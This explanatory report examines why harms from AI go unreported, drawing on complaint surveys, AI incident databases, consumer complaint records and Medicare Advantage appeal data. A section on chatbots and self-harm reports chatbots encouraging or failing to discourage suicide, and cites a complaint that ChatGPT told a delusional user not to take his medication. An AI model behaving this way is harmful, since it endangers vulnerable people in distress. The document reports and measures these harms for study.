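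Knowing that AI was involved can also affect where people take a complaint. Across its three experiments, *Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes* (2025) found that consumers who got a bad result from AI were more likely than those who got one from a person to turn to a different, human decision-maker to change it. They expected a human to be easier to persuade.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction? (2026)*, job seekers chose between invented hiring processes whose features varied at random. Offering an appeal made a process more attractive, and the effect was 2.5 percentage points larger when a human was already involved than when AI decided alone. That difference disappears under another common statistical model, so it may not be real. Either way, there is no sign that people want an appeal more when they know AI is deciding alone.

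### Silence when the cause is no secret

Most people don't report a harm even when they know exactly what caused it. Victims of consumer fraud can usually say what they paid for and whom they paid. Anderson used surveys that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017.

| Whom the victims complained to | Share of victims |
|---|---|
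| Anyone beyond family and friends | about 45% |
| The seller or manufacturer | 30% |
| A card company, bank or other payment service | about 12% |
| A Better Business Bureau (a private body that handles complaints about firms) | just over 2% |
| The local police or a local consumer agency | 1.5% |
| A state or federal authority | under 1% |

In total, 4.8% of victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The hypothetical lender example earlier assumed that 5% of people who notice a harm complain. That looks about right for complaints to an authority, but too low for complaints to the company.

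Complaint rates also vary with the type of fraud. Of the victims who paid for something that never arrived, 58% complained to somebody, compared with less than 20% of those who bought a fraudulent computer repair. This is what one would expect if people complain most about the losses they can see, since anyone can tell that a parcel has not come but few customers can check a repair. The difference may also partly reflect the sums involved.

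Medicine provides a second baseline, which is better in one way because researchers can look for the harms themselves. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed studies that searched intensively for harmful drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. Across 37 studies from 12 countries, the median share that went unreported was 94%. It was 85% in 19 studies that each looked at a particular serious reaction to a particular drug.

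A patient's chart names the drug, which gives the doctor more information than a notice that AI was involved, but doctors can still doubt that the drug was to blame. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviews 65 studies of why staff do not report. In 29 studies (44.6%), some staff were afraid of looking foolish over a mere suspicion or reported only when they were sure. In 22 (33.8%), some believed it was nearly impossible to be certain that a drug had caused a reaction. Not knowing what or how to report (86.2%) and procrastination or lack of time (84.6%) appeared in more studies. These percentages show how widespread each reason is across studies, not how many reports it prevents.

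If AI harms resemble these cases, roughly 95% of affected people would not complain to any authority even if they were all told about the AI. Not knowing about the AI can therefore explain only a small part of why so many people don't complain, but telling them could still greatly increase the number of complaints. Suppose that 2% of unaware people complain to an authority and that 4.8% would if they knew. The share who don't complain would fall only from 98% to 95.2%, but the authority would receive 2.4 times as many complaints and could see a pattern sooner.

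Reporting can also rise when people have learned nothing new about the cause. After the FTC redesigned its website to make complaining easier, complaints rose by 28%, mainly because more people finished the form (Grosz and Raval, 2024). The extra complaints were more likely to concern telemarketing and impostor scams, in which people less often report losing money.

Organisations that know they use AI often don't report its harms either. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 in a public collection and found that developers and the companies and government bodies using their systems had disclosed few of them.

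### Blaming a person for what a machine did

People can't blame an AI they don't know about, so they blame themselves or someone else. The Facebook users blamed themselves and their friends. A claimant may blame the clerk who signed a letter, and a patient may blame a doctor.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem, in which a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots.

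Everybody knew that the aircraft had an autopilot. Hidden AI should make the crumple zone worse, because the person complaining doesn't know there is anything to blame except a human. Suppose a hospital uses software to sort scans by urgency, and the software puts a scan showing cancer near the bottom of the list. The patient learns that nobody looked at the scan for three weeks and complains about the radiologist. The radiologist worked through the list in order, so the hospital may decide that the department was simply busy. It will find the software's error only if somebody asks how the list was ordered.

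No one seems to have counted how often clerks or clinicians take the blame for AI that the complainant did not know about. Elish's argument is based on case studies, and applying it to hidden AI is an inference, though the Facebook interviews make that inference more believable.

Some people blame "the system", which is less likely to be wrong than naming a specific cause but not much more useful. A claimant who says that the system stopped her benefits could mean the software, the rules or the government. An official who reads her complaint can tell that she is angry about the decision, but not which of these she blames.

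Disclosing the AI does not guarantee that blame reaches the organisation responsible. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies in which people read about discrimination, mostly against women applying for jobs. Readers were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had, because they thought the algorithm less likely to be prejudiced. In the last study, 225 men rated how liable the company was for intentional discrimination on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 67 when a human resources specialist had rejected the women and 49 when an algorithm had, a fairly large difference (0.61 standard deviations).

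These participants were observers, and the last study deliberately left out women, the group that the fictional company had harmed. In another sample, women's outrage fell less clearly than men's. Observers still matter to detection, because journalists, jurors and officials often decide whether a victim's complaint goes further. Among Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew the most about AI were the least outraged by the algorithm's discrimination.

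Knowing about the algorithm's makers did affect observers' outrage. In a separate experiment, participants who read that the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly were about as outraged as if a human had discriminated. A bare statement that AI was used leaves out this kind of information.

### Blaming a machine for what people did

People who expect AI everywhere make the opposite mistake of blaming it for harm it did not cause. For example, the Apple Card complaints described earlier blamed an algorithm for sex discrimination that the regulator did not find.

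Amazon's recruiting tool is another possible source of such mistakes. From 2014 the company developed a program that rated job applicants from one to five stars, and it marked down CVs containing terms such as "women's chess club captain". Bigman and colleagues use it as their model of algorithmic discrimination, but add that Amazon says it never used the program. If that is right, a woman whom Amazon rejected in those years and who later blamed the algorithm was wrong. Human recruiters had rejected her, and an investigation would have needed to examine their decisions.

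Even people who are right that an algorithm is involved may be wrong about what it does. Eslami and colleagues mention earlier research on teenagers who added product names to their Facebook posts because they believed the site favoured posts with commercial keywords. A complaint based on such a belief would send an investigator to the wrong part of the system.

An applicant who fails a simple income check may also accuse the lender of using biased AI. The lender can truthfully reply that it doesn't use any, and the complaint may end there even if the income rule is unfair.

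Research on blame rarely separates these possibilities, because participants usually know whether an AI made the decision. In the first experiment of *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants rated how much blame an AI system, its developer and the company using it each deserved for rejecting a female programmer. The stated reason was either her lack of experience or her sex, but every version said that the company's hiring AI had made the decision. To measure misattribution, a researcher would have to omit that statement for some participants and see whom they blamed. The researcher would also have to include it in some cases where a person had made the decision.

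### Staff who use AI without telling anyone

Sometimes the organisation does not know about the AI either. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI at work and presented its output as their own. The figure covers everything from a polished email to a decision on someone's claim, so it doesn't measure how often hidden use harms anyone.

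Suppose a caseworker at a benefits office pastes a long file into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The summary leaves out a medical report, and the caseworker refuses the claim. The claimant appeals and wins. The office's records show who handled the claim but not that she used a chatbot, so the office concludes that she was careless and perhaps sends her for training. If five colleagues use the same chatbot in the same way and make similar mistakes, the office blames each of them for carelessness too and misses the common cause.

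Here the office couldn't have sent the claimant an accurate notice, and if asked for an explanation, it would have given a false one. Only the caseworker could attribute the error correctly, and she has good reasons not to. She may have broken a rule, and admitting it would make her look worse than an ordinary oversight would. Health staff have similar worries about reporting drug reactions. Fear of being involved in a lawsuit came up in 19 of the 65 studies that García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed.

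Elish's idea fits this case only in part. The caseworker takes the blame for the chatbot's omission, but she chose to use the chatbot and could have read the file herself, so blaming her is partly fair. But blaming her still leaves the other claimants unprotected, because nobody goes back to check the summaries the chatbot wrote for them.

### A refused claim and a hidden price

Not knowing that AI was involved may matter less than it seems, because people can complain about an outcome without knowing its cause. A driver whose insurer refuses to pay for a damaged car can complain to the insurer, then to an ombudsman, without ever learning whether a person or a model turned her down. Much of the evidence supports this. Refused customers blame whoever made the decision, willingness to sue differed only slightly in the RAND experiment, and fraud victims complain most often to the seller, who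 is easy to identify.

For refusals, then, the objection is largely right about whether people complain, but weaker on whether their complaints succeed. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse a model's decision: wrong data about the person, relevant facts that the model left out, and conflicting predictions from other models that are just as well supported. The driver could look for wrong data or missing facts whether a person or a model had refused her. But she would be unlikely to ask whether an equally good model would have accepted her claim unless she knew that a model had been involved. Even then, she couldn't check for herself, because only the insurer could run the other models.

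The objection fails when people can't see the outcome. Suppose the same driver renews her insurance for €620, while a neighbour with the same car and record pays €540 because a model predicts that he would shop around. She pays the quoted price, as she does every year, and loses €80 without anything prompting her to complain.

Knowing about the model could give her a reason to ask the neighbour. The Facebook study offers some support for this, since a few participants who had learned about the filtering started visiting their friends' pages to check for posts they had missed. Comparison also helped people discover the algorithm. Of the 15 people who had known about it from the start, 12 had worked it out at least partly by noticing that they saw far more from some friends than from others. Insurance premiums are harder to compare than Facebook posts, because a friend's page is a click away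 but most people don't discuss their premiums.

The driver most needs to know that the insurer sets a different price for each customer. Whether it uses AI or a spreadsheet matters less, and a notice that mentioned AI but not personal prices might not prompt her to ask anyone what they pay. Even if she did ask, most neighbours would differ from her in age, mileage or claims history, any of which could justify a higher premium. As with the Apple Card, it would probably take a regulator with every customer's data to tell whether hers was justified.

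## What do AI incident databases catch and miss?

People often estimate how much harm AI does by counting the entries in a public incident database. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Both rely mainly on news reports, so they usually include a harm only if the news has reported it as involving AI.

### How a news story becomes an entry

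Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID) through a web form. Editors review it and group reports of the same event under one number. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that most of the early entries were found through Google searches. A research assistant began with an existing list of links, searched for related keywords and opened whatever looked relevant in the first three pages of results. The document advises readers to treat the collection as a record of "public incidents", those notorious enough to be covered by the popular or research press.

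A small group of people submits most of the reports. Mengesha and colleagues count 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. But most submitters send in a single report and a handful send hundreds, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). The most prolific are current or former editors of the database, and almost all the reports are in English. Most contributors submit an incident because they happen to read an article about it, not because they search for incidents.

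AIM is largely automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how Event Registry, a news platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". The OECD retrieves only the events tagged with an AI concept, about 1,000 a day. A small language model removes those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common answer becomes the label. Articles that appear more than four days after the event are likely to become a separate entry.

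For their 2026 paper, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). Both databases have grown since. The AIID's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, and AIM listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November. AIM's total includes many entries that few people would call incidents. Six of its 17 newest entries then were hazards, including a forecast of job losses in Germany over the next 15 years and Norway's restrictions on new data centres.

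### Why a harm that nobody links to AI stays out

Suppose a local newspaper reports that 40 families lost their housing benefit because of "a computer error". Neither the council nor the reporter mentions AI, so Event Registry is unlikely to give the article an AI tag. The OECD looks for tags such as artificial intelligence, machine learning, self-driving car and facial recognition. Without one, the article never reaches the language models, even if they could have identified a risk-scoring system as the cause.

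They might well have done so. In November 2026 AIM added a hazard about the Bulgarian ombudsman's opposition to a proposed automated system for flagging medical disability decisions for review. The model's published reasoning was that AI involvement could reasonably be inferred from the description of the software. The model can infer AI involvement from a description, but only in stories that already have the tag.

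The AIID has no such automatic filter, but a contributor who reads about a computer error has no particular reason to submit the story.

An allegation that AI caused a harm is enough for the AIID to include it. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that editors often cannot establish whether a harm would have happened without the AI, so requiring proof would exclude many incidents. As a result, the database can include harms that AI didn't cause. The Apple Card complaint, for example, would have qualified more than a year before the regulator found no discrimination. The database can also miss harms that AI did cause, if nobody suspected AI.

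Some harms enter incident databases years late. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 entries that the AIID added between May and July 2026. One of them, added almost five years after the event, concerns Kimberlee Williams, whom police in Maryland wrongfully arrested in June 2021, allegedly after relying on a facial recognition lead.

The dates in Atherton's list suggest that such delays are more common for embedded AI. Of the first 122 entries, eight are in his groups for public-sector decisions and for employment, pricing and profiling. Three of those eight date from before 2025, compared with only two of the 64 entries about scams, political fakes, sexual images and other synthetic media. But eight entries are too few to measure a delay, and court cases, a common source for such stories, are slow whether or not anyone knew about the AI at the start.

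### What the entries are about

Atherton sorts the 148 new entries into ten groups. The table below merges his four groups on synthetic media (27 entries on scams, 25 on politics, 12 on sexual images and 12 others).

| Subject | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | 76 | 51% |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 | 13% |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | 12% |
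| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or delusions | 11 | 7% |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 7% |
| Decisions by public bodies and other institutions | 8 | 5% |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 | 3% |

The 51% is slightly too high, because the groups for scams and politics include a few entries without any fake image, video or voice.

Embedded AI in credit, hiring, insurance, welfare and pricing accounts for about 4% of the entries. This counts all five entries in the last row (fuel prices, rents, the scoring of job applicants, layoffs and the replacement of workers) and one from the row above, about access to social benefits. None of Atherton's descriptions mentions credit or insurance. Adding every decision by a public body or other institution, including two wrongful arrests and a military strike, would raise the share to only 9%.

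Atherton warns against reading these groups as a measure of how often harms occur, since they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. At least 15 of the 148 entries come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because he went back through local coverage after noticing fake election videos there. Without those 15, synthetic media would fall to 46% of the total and embedded AI would still be under 5%, so the Kosovo entries don't explain the difference between the two.

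Larger samples look similar. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the AIID as of March 2025 and found 41 Tesla crashes and 44 scams, nearly all of which used deepfakes. Their percentages imply that in about one entry in ten, a government body harmed the public with a system from a known outside developer, and a third of those entries involved the police. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses a language model to classify the whole database, reports that systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of incidents.

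One figure that seems to contradict this is a poor guide to how many entries involve embedded AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* puts 35% of AIID incidents in the "high risk" class of the EU's AI Act, which includes many systems for hiring, credit and welfare. But the class also covers much else, and language models are bad at assigning it. In a pilot with ten incidents, MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) found that four of eight models agreed with human reviewers on the risk class less often than chance would predict, though better instructions brought the best model up to the human level.

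The mix of topics in the reports has also changed with the news. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) grouped the AIID's reports by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent topics between 2015 and 2018. By 2019 journalists had shifted to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and by January 2022 there were many reports of bias in education, law and healthcare. After ChatGPT's release, attention shifted to generative AI in 2023.

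*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article that uses the MIT classification, finds that incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined since 2023, and that reports of discrimination fell in 2025. Lenders and welfare offices presumably kept using models after ChatGPT came out, so a good part of this shift probably comes from a change in what journalists write about.

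AIM shows similar swings. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts AIM's stories into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. A theme can lose share because the harm became rarer or because reporters turned to another topic, such as deepfakes.

### Which harms have the best odds

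Mengesha and colleagues give their own view of which harms are likely to get into a database.

| Odds of inclusion | Typical harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Sudden, dramatic and plainly caused by AI, with an English-speaking victim who has resources and speaks out | A regulator investigates a fatal crash involving a self-driving car |
| Moderate | Somebody has noticed and recorded it, but linking it to AI or making it public is difficult | Claimants take a biased algorithm to court |
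| Low | Slow and spread thinly over marginalised or remote people, with few records and reasons to keep quiet | The postcode-based credit model described earlier |

Embedded AI mostly belongs in the lower two rows, and it seems to move up to the middle row when somebody sues. Atherton's group for employment, pricing and profiling fits this pattern. He describes its contents as allegations, disputes and claims, which suggests that somebody had already publicly challenged the deployer before the AIID had an entry.

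Mengesha and colleagues expect these disadvantages to compound. If a harm from embedded AI were half as likely as a deepfake to get through each of their six filters, it would be 1/64 as likely to be recorded. The one-half is hypothetical, but it shows how modest disadvantages at each stage could leave embedded AI heavily underrepresented in a database even if it were no less harmful.

Embedded AI may also cause fewer or milder harms than deepfakes do. The 4% fits either explanation, because nobody knows how many harms of each kind occurred.

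An AIID entry can also cover one person or thousands. One covers the more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake, and another covers a man in Indore who lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped wrongly accuse families of fraud. It has a single entry, and the editors could not establish when the faulty algorithm came into use. If the databases counted affected people, embedded AI would probably make up more than 4% of the total.

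In the editors' experience, the hardest harms to record are those spread over thousands of people, which may be invisible in any one case. The driver who pays €80 too much for insurance is an example. Even if she found out, her story would hardly make the news, and an editor would need evidence about thousands of other customers to describe what had happened.

The AIID can also miss incidents that people have already attributed to AI. In Kosovo, local journalists had reported the fake videos and blamed AI for them, but the AIID lacked the incidents until an editor went looking. Better awareness among the people affected would have made no difference there, because no one was reading the Kosovan press and submitting what they found.

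### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tested their method on conversations in the United States in which people told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. They asked in how many of these the chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The source of this harm isn't hidden, because people in such conversations generally know that they are talking to AI.

The databases contain very few individual cases. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024, both about suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six described individuals, three reported safety tests, and three were general accounts, such as one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. AIM had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general accounts, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

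OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. To estimate the real number of such conversations, the researchers applied this share to everyone in the US who used a chatbot, an estimated 34 million people a week in January 2024 and 243 million by December 2025. This gives about 51,000 conversations a week in January 2024, and totals of about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

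The researchers then used OpenAI's comparisons of its models to estimate how often the chatbot responded badly. They put the share of undesirable responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying these rates gives 2.4 million conversations with undesirable responses in 2024 (60% of 4 million) and about 4 million in 2025.

These totals are probably too high because OpenAI measured the responses on conversations it described as challenging, and chatbots presumably do better on ordinary ones. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, but the companion apps popular with teenagers may do worse. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium.

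Dividing the three cases in AIM by the 4 million conversations does not give the share of harms that get recorded. The three cases are people who killed or physically injured themselves or others, whereas most of the 4 million conversations presumably did not end in an injury. One person can also have many such conversations, and the method may count a long one several times. Nobody knows how many people a chatbot has helped to harm themselves, which is the number needed to calculate a reporting rate.

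The AIID's general accounts make the division even less meaningful. The researchers' software also estimated that the 12 entries for 2025 described between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in total, nearly all of them from two general accounts. Dividing the upper figure by 4 million gives almost 3%, about 18,000 times the result from the six individual cases among the same entries.

Still, as with consumer fraud, harms can go unrecorded even when the affected person knows the cause. These conversations are private, and someone in distress may not see a bad response as harmful or may not want anyone to know about it. If the person dies, reporting falls to relatives, who may not know about the chatbot. They are then in much the same position as someone affected by an AI they never knew about.

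For harms this common and private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data instead of incident reports. They could attempt an estimate for chatbots only because OpenAI had published figures on its users. A similar estimate for credit scoring would require lenders to publish how many applicants their models wrongly turned down.

### What a rising count can mean

The AIID's count is climbing quickly. The 2026 AI Index, as the security firm RockCyber relays it, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. Such a count is the product of three quantities:

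recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The number of recorded incidents rises if people use AI more, if each use causes more harm, or if a larger share of harms is recorded. Suppose people used AI three times as much in 2025 as in 2024 and the share of harms recorded stayed the same. Recorded incidents grew by a factor of 1.55, so harms per use would have fallen by almost half (1.55 / 3 ≈ 0.52). If the share recorded had also doubled, harms per use would have fallen by about three-quarters.

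Something like this seems to have happened with chatbots and self-harm. The researchers estimate that harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.7 while conversations about suicide and self-harm tripled, so the average conversation became safer even as total harm grew. Allowing for uncertainty in their figures, they put the probability of that combination at only 59%. They couldn't make even an uncertain estimate for deepfake scams, although the databases contain many, because failed scams go unreported and nobody knows how many people the scammers targeted.

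Press attention affects what share of harms the databases record. An AIID editor told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That fall doesn't prove that AI is getting safer, because a boom in stories about AI companies and their stock prices would also lower the share.

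The editors' effort also affects how many entries are added. Atherton counted 108 new entries in the three months to January 2026 and 148 in the three months to July. The entries from Kosovo, of which there were at least 15, make up over a third of the increase of 40, although the earlier period may have included similar clusters.

Incident counts can also rise because people become more likely to attribute harm to AI. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI nearly doubled between 2022 and 2026, and a person who blamed "the computer" for a refused loan in 2022 might blame AI today. If so, some of the extra incidents are kinds of harm that already occurred but were not attributed to AI. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out when one year is compared with the next, but this bias may change as public awareness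 grows.

A law requiring lenders to tell applicants about their models could therefore raise the count without any additional harm, as the notice did in the invented example of the lender. Researchers could check for this by tracking all complaints about refused loans, whatever the applicants blame. If the total stays level while more of the complaints mention AI, better attribution is the more likely explanation.

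## What do complaint and appeal records show?

A researcher tracking every complaint about refused loans needs a record that accepts them all, whether or not the borrower suspects AI. Consumer agencies, equality bodies, health insurers and medical regulators keep records of this kind. The largest receive millions of cases a year, while the AI Incident Database has fewer than 2,000 entries. How useful these records are for finding a faulty model depends on whether the form has a field for the system's name, who fills it in, and what happens when that person doesn't know.

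### Complaints about lenders

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about loans, credit reports and bank accounts and sends them to the companies for a reply. In 2025 it sent over 6.5 million complaints to more than 4,000 companies, according to *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*, a statement from the consumer law group NCLC.

To file a complaint, a consumer picks a product and an issue from lists, names the company and describes what happened. The columns that the bureau has published for years cover these answers, the consumer's state and the type of reply the company gave, such as "closed with explanation". No column covers AI. A borrower can mention a model only in the written description, and she won't if she doesn't know one was used. The lender presumably knows, but the reply types don't cover what caused the decision.

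Researchers can still compare companies without knowing the causes. In *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the wording of CFPB complaints and details such as the company's name to predict which complaints would end in compensation. They found systematic differences between companies. Those differences could come from the companies' products, customers or generosity, so they justify looking at a company but aren't evidence that its AI model is bad.

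Searching the free text for words like "algorithm" would find only complaints from borrowers who suspected an algorithm was involved, and only some of those. The bureau published a consumer's written account only if the consumer agreed, as the law firm Manatt explains in *CFPB Updates Complaint Portal and Seeks Public Input on Intake Process*. In August 2026 the data vendor Cobalt Intelligence counted 3.8 million published accounts among 17.2 million complaints, about 22%.

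On 14 August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing consumers' accounts of their complaints, saying they were unverified, one-sided and liable to mislead. It is moving the old accounts to an online reading room, and it still collects complaints and shares them with other agencies. Outsiders can search past complaints for signs of a faulty model, but they mostly have to rely on officials to search new ones. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the bureau, objected in a statement published by Protect Borrowers that the accounts are "the earliest warning system we have for what's breaking in the economy".

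In February 2026, the bureau also added three pages about credit report complaints that people must click through before they can file any complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). Consumer advocates expect this to reduce complaints, which is plausible because the FTC received 28% more after it made its own form easier to use. A fall in CFPB complaints in 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that lenders' models had improved.

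### Searching complaints for AI

The FTC keeps its reports in Consumer Sentinel, a database it shares with law enforcement. The FTC received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, and its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) shows that it was still running the database last winter.

In 2023, FTC staff searched the previous 12 months of complaints and found thousands of concerns about AI, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. The concerns included bias, the use of personal data, poor customer service and scams. But the staff did not check whether AI was involved, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, so the total reflects only what people suspected.

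Two years later a journalist used a public records request to get complaints about the leading AI companies. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* puts the number at about 200. Anthropic customers complained about usage limits, and one ChatGPT user was upset that it had recalled a name and school after its memory was cleared. A few people confused cryptocurrency services with Elon Musk's company xAI. Searching by company name finds complaints from people who use a product sold as AI, and sometimes from their families. In one complaint that Gizmodo obtained, a woman in Utah reported that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having delusions, not to take his medication. The same search would miss a complaint from a bank customer rejected by a model, because she would name the bank.

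Searching for the word "AI" has the opposite problem, because it can also find complaints in which no AI was used. Bloomberg obtained FTC complaints about advertisements that mentioned AI and reported a sharp rise in the year to March 2024. PYMNTS's *FTC Sees Jump in AI-Related Scams on Social Media* explains that some of the advertisements used AI and others only claimed to. For example, a fraudster may promise profits from an AI trading program that doesn't exist.

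The FBI's complaint centre first included a section on AI-related scams in its annual report in 2026. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints about these scams and almost $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint. Like the survey answers about online fraud, these figures depend on victims' guesses about whether AI was involved.

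### Complaints to European authorities

Under the European Union's data protection law, people can complain to a national authority about how an organisation has used their data, including in decisions made by a computer alone. Almost by definition, anyone who complains about an automated decision knows or suspects that a computer made it. Someone who doesn't suspect this might instead complain that a lender holds wrong information or won't show them their file, and the authority would probably record the case as a complaint about accuracy or access. Even a complete count of complaints about automated decisions would therefore leave out most cases of unnoticed use.

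An equality body can start an investigation from the outcome of a decision. The Finnish loan applicant had only a refusal and a remark about statistical scoring to show the ombudsman, and the investigation uncovered the formula.

Finding other cases like his would be harder. Equality bodies commonly sort complaints by the ground of discrimination, such as sex, age or language, so his case would be filed with complaints about landlords and employers who had never used a model. If a second borrower complained about another lender that used the same formula, an official could connect the two complaints only by remembering the first or by finding the formula in both files.

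### Few appeals and many reversals

Appeals are better evidence of error than complaints, because someone reviews the decision. Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, has hundreds of thousands of appeals a year. Nearly all of its 33 million members need their insurer's approval in advance for some services, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility. Insurers must report their numbers of approvals, denials and appeals to the government, and the health research organisation KFF analyses these figures.

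KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, or about 470,000. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 380,000.

If four out of five appealed denials are overturned, some of the 3.6 million that nobody appealed were probably errors that went undetected. The reversal rate doesn't show how many, because the appealed denials aren't a random sample. Doctors may appeal only when they have a strong case, and a frail patient with an equally strong case may be too ill to appeal.

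The reversals already made up 9.3% of all denials (0.115 × 0.807). The rest depends on a number that nobody has measured:

| Unappealed denials that an appeal would have reversed (assumed) | Resulting share of all denials |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 80.7%, the same as for appealed denials | 81% |

On the 20% assumption, about 730,000 patients' requests would have succeeded if someone had appealed.

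Some evidence counts against the lowest figures. If people appealed only the strongest cases, the success rate should fall as they appealed more denials. The share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials every year. In 2024, CVS Health had the highest share of denials appealed (19.9%), and California Insider reports that it reversed over 90% of those appealed. Kaiser had the lowest share appealed (1.6%) and reversed only 51% of those. This evidence is weak because the denials differ between years and between insurers, and Kaiser, unusually, runs its own hospitals.

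A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. But such a high reversal rate isn't inevitable. In traditional Medicare, which requires advance approval for far fewer services, only 28.7% of appeals succeeded in 2022.

Denial rates can also mislead. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests, the highest share of any large insurer, and Elevance denied 4.2%, the lowest. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth only one, so each denied about 13 requests per 100 members.

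KFF's figures do not distinguish decisions that involved AI from those that didn't, so a wrong denial caused by a model would look the same as one caused by a tired reviewer or a missing form.

### The allegations about nH Predict

The best-known allegations about AI in Medicare Advantage concern nH Predict, a program that predicts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. Former patients and their families are suing both companies, alleging that they used the program to deny care that the patients' policies covered.

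UnitedHealth denies this. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, the company's health services business, told Becker's that the tool is a guide for families and care providers and is not used to make coverage decisions. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. The two sides were still arguing over possible defences and damages in August 2026, when the plaintiffs filed *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

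UnitedHealth's policy documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the surviving legal claims depend on whether the company kept to that. A patient who had read her policy would have had good reason to think that only people had decided her claim, and no reason to mention a program in her appeal.

Humanoid Liability, a website on AI lawsuits, lists the program's alleged error rate of 90% beside a reversal rate on appeal of over 90%. If the error rate comes from the reversal rate, it too describes only the denials that somebody appealed. A high reversal rate is also normal in Medicare Advantage, with or without AI. KFF's 80.7% doesn't measure the program's accuracy either, because it concerns requests for approval in advance, while the lawsuit also concerns notices that end coverage for care already under way.

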